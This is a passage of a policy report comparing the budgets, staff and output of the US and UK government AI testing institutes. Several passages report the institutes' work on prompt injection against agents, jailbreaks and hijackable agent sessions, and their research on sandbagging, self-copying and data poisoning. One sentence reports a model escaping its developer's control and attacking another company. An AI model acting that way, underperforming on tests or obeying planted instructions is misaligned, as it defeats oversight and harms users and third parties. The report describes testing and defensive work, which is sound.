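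The administration then gave the institute a good deal more to do. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a national strategy, named the institute in many of its recommendations. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sorted these and Lutnick's instructions into four kinds of work:

- bringing experts on frontier AI into government
- developing tests and standards, including ways to find hidden "backdoors" in foreign models
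- tracking AI progress at home and abroad, and running tests continuously
- sharing the findings, working with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies

Some of these tasks would be demanding even for a large organisation. IFP noted, for example, that finding backdoors is still an open research problem. Under the plan, the institute would also help set up a centre through which banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

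The plan listed what agencies "should" do, so it was not legally binding, and it provided no funding. The institute had started in much the same way, because the executive order of 30 October 2023 also gave NIST tasks without funding. IFP thought doing everything on the list would cost several times what the institute had.

### Ten million dollars, three years running

The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 did not include the increase NIST had requested and left the institute with the same $10 million as in 2024.

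The fiscal 2026 law is better evidence of what Congress wanted, because members negotiated it line by line after a record-breaking government shutdown. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026 and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying instructions, under which NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the institute. NIST could therefore give the institute less than $10 million, provided it spent at least $55 million on AI research and measurement overall.

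Congress also tightened its control over how agencies funded by the bill used their money. They had to submit spending plans within 45 days, give 45 days' notice of layoffs, and seek approval before moving money away from listed programmes. The notice rule might have slowed dismissals like those of 2025, but the restrictions on moving money made it harder for a sympathetic NIST director to add to the institute's budget during the year.

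NIST also funded AI work outside the institute. It put $20 million into two centres run by the non-profit MITRE, to help manufacturers use AI and to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks, according to NIST. It was also planning a $70 million award for an institute on AI in manufacturing, according to the law firm King & Spalding. These awards may have covered several years, so they are not directly comparable with an annual budget, but they suggest that the institute's $10 million reflected priorities as well as a shortage of money.

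### A loan from a fund for old computers

In July 2024 the institute won $10 million from a second source that most accounts leave out, the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help federal agencies replace outdated computer systems. The fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists other awards that year, including $12 million to rebuild the weather service's website and $42 million for a system that handles injured federal workers' claims.

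A laboratory for testing frontier models was an unusual project for the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST argued that every agency wanted to use AI but none had a standard way to check it first. The institute would build testing tools, test models and their safeguards, write guidance and do research, so that agencies would not each have to solve the same problems. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), published by the General Services Administration (GSA), Locascio said the money would "build the foundation" of the institute and speed up its testing. GSA, which runs the fund, predicted that the project would save the government "billions of dollars". It gave no calculation, and savings that large are hard to believe from a $10 million project.

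The stated purpose was narrower than the institute's later duties, as IFP pointed out, but this probably made little practical difference. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, the project's status page, includes the study of "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both harmless and dangerous uses. Software that measures how well a model can hack is useful both to an agency considering buying the model and to officials worried about national security. The project survived the change of administration, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed it as active in June 2025 under the name "Improving AI Safety for a Smarter Future". The name on the fund's page now has "evaluations" in place of "safety".

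Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of the House, called this money a one-time grant, while IFP calls it a loan. The status page partly supports IFP, because it puts repayment at 20 percent. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Our investments* defines that figure as the share of the expected repayment that the agency has made, but the fund does not disclose how much it expects. NIST may therefore have to repay all of the $10 million or only some of it, out of its own budget.

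The undated status page shows that the fund had transferred all $10 million and that NIST had committed $6.2 million of it to specific costs. IFP spreads the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and so puts the institute's budget at about $15 million in each year. The table, in millions of dollars, uses the same method and assumes that NIST gave the institute the full amount Congress allowed.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
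|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2027, if Congress changes nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The even split is an assumption, since NIST could have spent some of the loan in the last weeks of fiscal 2024 and may have carried some past the end of 2026. Still, a flat appropriation would leave the institute with about a third less to spend once the loan ran out, even though its duties had multiplied. When the fund announced the award, Stevens told FedScoop, in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, that investing in AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already asked their colleagues for an additional $10 million and failed to get it.

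### What the institute produced in 2025

The institute's best-known work of 2025 was its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had caused alarm in Washington that January. The evaluation, published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The institute found the American models ahead on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

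In one set of security tests, the institute had each model work as an agent and planted malicious instructions in the material it read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

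DeepSeek was a convenient subject for an institute with little money and no legal powers. The company publishes its models' weights, so the institute could test them without negotiating access or meeting a release deadline. The work also suited the new mission, since Lutnick had asked for scrutiny of foreign AI and the results made American companies look good. That is a reason for some caution about the institute's choice of comparisons. But outsiders can test the same models, and a gap of 94 to 8 is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

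The institute also kept working with American developers. OpenAI credited it with finding two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with planted instructions could have taken control of the agent's session and posed as the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This work, which took a few skilled people rather than a large budget, is some of the clearest evidence that the institute's testing made a product safer.

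The volunteer consortium also continued. More than 140 experts attended its workshop on how AI agents use tools such as web browsers and databases. In August 2025 NIST published lessons from the workshop, including several proposed ways of classifying those tools, according to King & Spalding.

The team kept a respectable programme going through a year of dismissals and renaming, but it lacked the capacity to do everything the Action Plan called for. The government's readiness faced a harder test the following spring.

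### Two directors and no reports

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were far better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. IFP described a scramble in Washington, where the White House hastily set up a taskforce and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to it. IFP reasonably blamed a lack of expert staff in government, but a bigger testing team would not by itself have given other agencies access to the model.

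The institute had no stable leadership in these months. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became the institute's acting head while remaining director of NIST. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they still had not done so in November.

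An office of this size can keep running tests for some time without a permanent director. But it has more trouble recruiting senior people, settling access terms with companies and arguing for money, because the people it deals with want to know who will be in charge next year. These difficulties come from turnover rather than the size of the budget, and funding on the UK institute's scale would not have prevented the US institute's change of director every few months.

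The institute also stopped publishing. NIST announced the results of a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring, but by August members of Congress were asking why reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. The administration has not publicly explained why. The staff may have continued testing and sent their findings to other agencies, and some findings about hacking or biology would be dangerous to publish. But the published reports were the main evidence of what the country was getting for its $10 million. Without them, neither Congress nor anyone outside government can easily judge whether the institute needs more money or is spending its current budget well.

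The institute was renamed again in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came from a vocabulary rule for every agency and brought no new mission. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, so the new name describes the institute's work less accurately than the old one. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

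### $27 million, $20 million or $100 million

By 2026 almost everyone involved agreed that the institute needed more money. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million, which would have nearly tripled the appropriation. The request consisted of a base of $11 million and another $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. It is good evidence that the Trump administration was not trying to starve the institute of money, whatever it intended in February 2025. Officials had drawn up the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, so it did not reflect the alarm those models caused.

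In April, 26 organisations urged the House Appropriations Committee to raise both the $55 million for NIST's AI work and the institute's $10 million. Their letter, organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), did not propose a figure. OpenAI separately asked for more money and support for the institute. This may have been self-interested, since a developer might prefer one competent federal tester to differing state rules.

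H.R. 9363, a House bill sponsored by Obernolte, came closest to making the institute permanent. Commerce secretaries had created and renamed the institute, but no law required it to exist, which the bill would change. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

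Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly what the institute would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the argument to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the institute may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it too. The limit could hold the institute back however much money Congress later provided. In 2024, the UK institute had more trouble finding and paying specialists than getting the budget for them.

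Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made much the same point to the committee in July. He said the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that it was hard to compete with private employers for people who can test models. He proposed recruiting talented people for "tours of duty", a few years in government before they return to industry, and said this would take money. The hearing took place in the week that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the institute's work was urgent and repeated that it would need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

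These figures are a request, a proposed authorization and one member's estimate, none of which gives the institute any money. Obernolte was also drafting a wider bill that would both give the institute a legal basis and limit state AI laws. Those limits are much more contentious than the institute, and tying the two together could delay both.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Congress does not appear to have enacted an increase by early December, and on 8 November ABC News still reported the institute's allocation as $10 million a year.

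### Closer to the White House

In the same story, two former officials who spoke anonymously said the administration had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. In October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), so the arrangement was probably part of a broader move to centralise AI policy.

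Critics fear that the institute will lose its independence, and that political appointees close to the industry might soften or bury a finding that a leading American model could help someone make a biological weapon. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that such institutions work best when nonpartisan technical experts run them. NIST's reputation for neutrality was one of the institute's few advantages in 2024. The White House had also asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact without saying how it would check on them, a task for which an independent tester would be the obvious choice.

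Others see an opportunity, because an office that the president's staff consult every week is harder to overlook than a small unit inside a standards agency. It may also find it easier to get experts from the defence and intelligence agencies to take part, and its budget might grow. The White House decides what to request from Congress, and the fiscal 2028 budget will be its next chance to ask for much more. IFP also listed sources of money that need no new appropriation, such as unspent Commerce Department funds set aside for one-off investments, or payments from other agencies for tests. Commerce officials would be more likely to use these if the White House pressed them to.

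The fear seems better founded than the hope so far, though the evidence for both is thin. The reports stopped before the new arrangement became public, and apparently before it began, so the arrangement probably didn't cause the institute to stop publishing. But it makes an acting director, who already has an agency to run and answers to the same administration, less likely to start publishing unwelcome results again. The administration had asked for $27 million months earlier, when the institute still reported only through NIST, and Congress had not provided it. Closer ties to the White House might produce a larger request, but Congress would still decide whether to fund it.

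## 2025 onward: the UK institute's budget becomes a fixed yearly line

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

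Most of the institute's research already fitted this description. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept in the remit the risk that AI systems might cause harm without anyone misusing them. The clearest loss was research on unfair treatment. The demonstration at Bletchley in which a model gave less ambitious advice to working-class users would probably fall outside the new remit.

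Kyle did not mention the institute's budget or number of posts in the letter. In April DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to the institute for 2025–26 and called it "continued investment". That was close to Viscount Camrose's 2023 figure of £65 million a year, so the renaming seems to have left the budget roughly unchanged, and the institute presumably had to pay for the new crime team out of it.

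### £66 million, then £60 million a year

The Spending Review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030. That is £60 million a year, 9 percent less than its 2025–26 allocation of £66 million, the figure the institute still advertises. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for getting economic benefits from AI.

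A footnote in the yearly plans that DSIT (2025) published in October describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The department did not explain how £60 million would maintain operations for which it had allocated £66 million. The higher figure may have included one-off costs, or officials may have expected savings.

The institute was one of only two of the nine organisations and programmes listed by the department that would receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The other was Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, which was falling partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research, would rise from £184 million to £400 million.

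Inflation makes the cut larger. The table shows what the institute's allocation would be worth in 2025–26 prices if prices rose by 2 or 3 percent a year. These rates are illustrative, not official forecasts. The last column shows the 2023 pledge at Camrose's figure. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Financial year | Allocation | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation | 2023 pledge |
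|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 65 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 65 |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 65 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 65 |

By the last year, inflation would leave the institute able to buy 16 to 19 percent less than in 2025–26. The previous government's pledge was not adjusted for inflation either, so the £60 million budget should be compared directly with the £65 million pledged, a shortfall of about 8 percent. Over the six years from 2024–25, the institute would receive about £371 million instead of £390 million.

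The institute also had a planned budget for four years ahead, which helps it sign contracts and recruit people from secure jobs. But the department warned that it might move money between years or take it from programmes that underspent.

### About 200 staff, half of them technical

*Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for a new director, gives the most complete staffing figure, approximately 200 people, including more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026) also reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The technical team had more than tripled from about 30 researchers in May 2024, but neither figure shows how much of that growth happened in 2025.

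The institute grew this fast partly because it could bypass the usual hiring process. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can legally exempt appointments from open competition. The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work within about a week of applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

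The two organisations devised "class approvals". The regulator approved a type of role and how the institute would fill it, including technical and behavioural interviews, instead of approving each appointment separately. The institute could then hire a small number of people within those limits. It reported back on how it used the approvals, and the regulator later expanded the pilot and raised the department's allowance for exceptions. Other public bodies have since received the same arrangement.

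Such changes cost very little and probably helped recruitment as much as several million pounds would have. They also risk favouritism, because fewer people hear about a job when the institute fills it without open competition. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior posts, which gives outsiders a partial check.

Pay changed less than the hiring process. ResumeGeni's copy of a later job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, put most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The lowest band combined a base salary of £35,720 with an allowance of about £30,000 to £40,000. The £145,000 maximum was the same as in the institute's earlier pay scale, so inflation had probably made its best offers less attractive.

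Salaries do not appear to take up most of the budget. If 100 technical staff earned £105,000 on average, the middle of the advertised range, and 100 other staff earned £60,000, their salaries would come to £16.5 million a year, or roughly £22 million with pension contributions and employers' tax. Pay rises of 3 percent a year would add less than £3 million by 2029–30. The institute could keep its existing team on a flat £60 million, but rising costs would leave less for new posts, outside contracts, computing and grants.

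### Changes at the top

The institute does not appear to have published a turnover rate, but several of its early leaders have left their posts. Oliver Ilott moved up to run the department's Emerging Technology and AI group. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, served as interim director from 2025. The June 2026 advertisement for a permanent successor offered £100,000 to £162,500, so a director at the bottom of the range would earn £45,000 less than a senior engineer on £145,000.

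Jade Leung stepped down from her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

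By the end of that month the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The institute's short contracts made some turnover inevitable. But Leung and Irving left their full-time roles within months of each other, which was a serious test because they had built the research programme and their reputations had helped attract other researchers.

### More research on each model

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. These tests went back to November 2023, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) confirms. The institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, so it probably added about 15 in the next 13 months.

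It was therefore testing models at much the same rate with a far larger team. This does not mean that the extra staff achieved little. The number of important new models depends on the developers, and the institute used its additional people to study each one more thoroughly and to do research that a small team could not have done:

- a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself
- methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test
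- a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which appeared in *Science*
- research with Anthropic on "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting a tiny part of its training data

The persuasion study is the clearest example of what a larger budget can buy, because recruiting tens of thousands of people takes money and researchers who can spend months on one question.

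The institute attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Beaumont wrote that the institute's work with developers had led to concrete fixes. A separate exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number presumably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same flaw, so it is a poor measure of how many problems developers had to fix.

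The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, brought together two years of these tests. In May 2024, most models had roughly matched specialists on the institute's chemistry and biology questions. The institute wrote in the director's advertisement that the new findings showed AI surpassing expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber security.

A report of this kind depends more on the organisation's stability than on its size. The organisation has to keep the old tests, run comparable versions on each new model and have access to models from several rival companies. The institute presented combined results, so readers could follow the overall trend but could not easily compare developers.

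### Grants and other people's money

The institute also expanded its funding for outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million for work on safeguards, control and other unsolved problems in AI security. Each project could receive up to £200,000, as in the first round of systemic safety grants, so the fund could support at least 25 teams.

The Alignment Project, launched that July, was larger. It funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The programme began with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, charities, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to the AI Security Institute, it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams by June 2026. The average award was about £450,000, enough to support a small group for a year or two.

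Public money paid for only part of the £27 million. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was contributing $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. If the £27 million includes that grant, no more than about £21 million came from public funds, and contributions from the other partners would reduce the figure further. The institute did not give a full breakdown in its advertisement. It would be wrong to add the whole £27 million to the institute's budget or to treat it all as public spending.

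The partners let the institute support far more research than it could comfortably have paid for alone. Some of them were companies whose models the institute tests. Supporting basic research gives a company no direct control over those tests, but publishing how much each partner contributed and who chose the grant recipients would reduce the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### The law that did not arrive

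In November 2024 Kyle said that an AI bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would operate with some independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill. Two years later the institute was still part of a government department and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out, still relied on the developers' goodwill. The inspection powers that ministers proposed for the cyber security bill would not make the institute a separate body.

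The institute's finances would have been easier to follow if it were a separate body. ARIA, which has its own Act of Parliament, has its own entry in the department's chart of spending for 2025–26. It spent £152 million, compared with its research allocation of £184 million, so it probably underspent. The institute has no entry, so the chart does not show whether it spent its £66 million.

Parliamentary questions have produced few details. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the department, listed international partnerships but gave no funding or staffing figures.

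Ministers can cut the funding of an arm's-length body too, so legal status would not have protected the institute's budget. It might have given the institute more control over pay and hiring, depending on the terms. It would also have reduced the uncertainty when the government reorganised the institute's parent department.

### A department breaks up

DSIT reorganised its internal groups in April 2026, and the government broke up the department three months later. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on much of its work, while the institute was to move to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, received a post in both departments, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

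Budgets normally move with the teams they pay for, so the institute should have kept its £60 million. The change was apparently still incomplete in late autumn. The institute's website described it as part of DSIT on 30 November, the date of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government, so the move could help the institute get its warnings to other departments. But it also separated the institute from the officials who managed the national research budget and had negotiated its exceptions to normal hiring rules. The institute will need its new department to continue those arrangements, which matter to its daily work.

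### Another £120 million

The government abandoned the flat budget a year after publishing it. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, chancellor John Healey announced an "additional £120 million" for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. In the preceding months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing concern about such risks.

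According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the money was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. Healey also announced £165 million for biological security, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for cyber defence. The institute therefore received less than a third of the £415 million for AI security.

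It is unclear how many years the £120 million covers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) specifies £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs but gives no period for the institute's money. The annual budget varies widely with the period assumed, as the table shows in millions of pounds.

| Period | Extra per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years from April 2027 | 60 | 120 |
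| Three years from April 2027 | 40 | 100 |
| Four years from April 2026 | 30 | 90 |

Three years seems the most natural reading, because new money usually starts in the next financial year and the department's existing plans end in March 2030. That would raise the institute's yearly budget by two-thirds. Whichever period applies, the institute will have £360 million for the four years from April 2026 if it receives the whole sum by March 2030. This is £100 million more than the 2023 pledge would have provided, and far more than it needs to offset inflation.

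Hiring will probably limit how quickly the institute can use the money. At about £136,000 for each technical employee, including pension and tax, £40 million a year would pay for nearly 300 more, but the institute took about three years to hire its first 100. It will also have to compete for biologists who understand AI with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is due to get £100 million of the biological security money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The institute can spend money faster on computing, contracts and grants, but it still needs experienced staff to decide what to buy and to check the results.

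## Comparing the money, the people and the results

The £120 million that Britain announced in October 2026 will widen an already large funding gap between the two institutes. The table compares them, using the British financial year for "UK" rows and the American fiscal year for "US" rows. Budgets are allocations or legal ceilings, not actual spending, and dollar equivalents use a rate of $1.34 to the pound. An "e" marks an estimate and a dash marks missing data.

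| Year | Budget | In $ million | Total staff | Technical staff | Compute | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023–24 | £35m (e) | 47 | – | 23 (February 2024) | Priority access promised | Some public models |
| US 2024 | Up to $10m | 10 | At least 7 | – | – | None reported |
| UK 2024–25 | £65m (e) | 87 | – | Over 30 (May 2024) | Priority on Dawn and parts of Isambard-AI (e) | 16 in all by November 2024 |
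| US 2025 | $15m (e) | 15 | 20–30 (e) | – | – | 6 named in reports |
| UK 2025–26 | £66m | 88 | – | Over 100 (March 2026) | Priority on both machines | Over 30 in all by December 2025 |
| US 2026 | $15m (e) | 15 | Under 67 (e) | – | – | Over 40 evaluations in all by May 2026 |
| UK 2026–27 | £60m before the October increase | 80 | About 200 (June 2026) | Over 100 | Priority in programmes worth over £1.5bn | – |
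| US 2027 | $10m so far | 10 | – | – | – | – |

The British estimates for the first two years come from what officials told Parliament, and the American figure of $15 million is calculated with the modernization loan spread evenly over two years. The US staff figure for 2026 is the least reliable in the table. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, says the UK institute has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart. The US institute has fewer than 67 people if that compares total staff, or closer to 33 if Transformer used the British technical count of about 100.

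Even the British headcount varies by source. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK institute had roughly 100 employees, half the number the institute gave in its own advertisement a month later. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff.

The last column counts models for the UK institute but evaluations for the US institute, the unit used in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The US institute may evaluate one model several times, before and after release. Dividing the money by these counts is a nearly worthless way to compare the institutes' efficiency. It gives about $0.8 million for each American evaluation and $6.7 million for each British model, but the British money also paid for grants, long research projects and an international report, and nobody outside the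 two institutes knows how much work went into a typical American evaluation.

### Eight times, six times or thirteen times

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ mainly because some leave out the American loan and some use Britain's lower allocation for the years from April 2026.

| UK budget | In $ million | Multiple of $10m | Multiple of $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60m | 80.4 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
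| £66m | 88.4 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £100m | 134.0 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

The Associated Press figure of one-eighth, which ABC News carried, matches a comparison of £60 million with $10 million. Transformer's "almost six times" matches a comparison of £66 million with $15 million. Both are fair, but Transformer's lower multiple better reflects what the institutes could spend in fiscal 2025 and 2026. The £100 million row shows what the UK institute would have each year if the extra £120 million runs for three years from April 2027. If the American institute had used up its loan by then and Congress had not increased its funding, Britain would be spending about 13 times as much.

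The New York Times reported that the UK institute has £360 million in government backing and that its American counterpart will receive about $10 million "this year". The newspaper gave no period for the British sum. Converted to dollars, it is 48 times the American figure, a ratio six times too high as a comparison of annual funding.

The gap in staff between the two institutes was smaller than the gap in money. In late 2024 the UK institute's budget was nearly six times as large as the US institute's, but it had perhaps 45 technical researchers, compared with 20 to 30 staff of all kinds at the US institute. The UK institute spent part of the extra money on things other than salaries, such as grants and contracts, and left part unspent because it was still hiring.

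### What $10 million buys

In its cost model, IFP sets every salary at $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices, administration and other running costs, which brings the total to about $350,000 a person. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people but no computing, contracts or grants. If the institute also spent what IFP recommends on those items, it could afford about 22 people, or 33 with the loan. These numbers fit the outside estimates of the institute's size quite well.

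The multiplier matters a great deal because $10 million would cover nearly 50 senior scientists on pay and benefits alone. IFP took the 1.8 from NIST's ratio of internal running costs to salaries. NIST runs physics laboratories in decaying buildings, so its average overhead may be too high for people who mostly need computers and a secure room. IFP also adds 10 percent for "other overhead", which may count some costs twice.

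Staff cost less in the UK than in the US. A technical employee at the UK institute costs roughly £136,000 ($182,000) including pension and tax, but excluding offices and administration. Dividing the whole £60 million budget by 200 staff gives £300,000 (about $400,000) each, but much of that pays for outside research and equipment. Some of the eightfold difference in budgets therefore reflects a different mix of spending.

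### IFP's estimate of what the US institute needs

In May 2026 IFP tried to estimate the cost of all the work that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had assigned to the US institute. It asked members of leading testing organisations what the work would require, compared their answers with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute, and estimated the cost of two versions of the US institute.

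The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and keep a small team in international standards bodies. It would meet industry and other outside groups twice a year, and it could do little to guide what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI. The White House had already requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, so it was in effect asking for this version.

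The equipped version, at up to $84 million, would do everything on the list. IFP divides its cost as follows.

| Work | $ million |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Tracking AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and compute | 32.0 |
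| Total | 84.0 |

The first four lines would fund about 149 people at $350,000 each. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten others, which adds 15 to 25. It budgets contracts and grants at 10 percent of staff and overhead costs, and compute at 8 percent. The total comes to $74 million to $79 million, a little below the "up to" figure. Compute would get only about $5 million a year, enough to run tests but not to train large models.

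The result is an organisation of about the same size as the UK institute, with a similar cost of $84 million (£63 million). The match suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't independent confirmation, because IFP had already checked its staffing against the UK institute.

Some of IFP's assumptions probably raise the estimate and others lower it. IFP applies the same salary to everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also assumes that tests, once built, can run "for many years" before they need major updates. The UK institute's experience suggests they will need updating sooner, because it had to keep writing harder hacking tasks as models improved. If American tests become outdated as quickly, the $24.6 million for developing them would have to continue indefinitely, whereas IFP expects to move some of those engineers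 to other work after the first wave.

IFP's largest figure is $850 million a year, its estimate of what the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to such a centre as Britain does. This looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of Britain's £60 million to £66 million would be $320 million to $360 million. To reach $850 million, the British total would have to be about £500 billion to £540 billion, which is close to departments' day-to-day spending, excluding state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. IFP may have used that narrower total. An institute also does not need to grow with the size of its government, since a hacking test costs about the same to write in either country.

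IFP advocates more funding, and its interviewees worked in the field that the funding would expand. It calls $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it with the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The comparison is good for persuading Congress but irrelevant to whether testers need the money. IFP's itemised estimate is still the most useful public one, because readers can change the assumptions they doubt. But it covers a long list of duties, and Congress could reasonably decide to fund fewer of them.

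### Access on a small budget

The two institutes' budgets explain the depth of their testing fairly well but hardly explain their access to models. The US institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when its funding was capped at $10 million and its team was only months old. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under the same appropriation. NIST said that developers frequently give the US institute versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which the UK institute had listed among the conditions for a good test. The new agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

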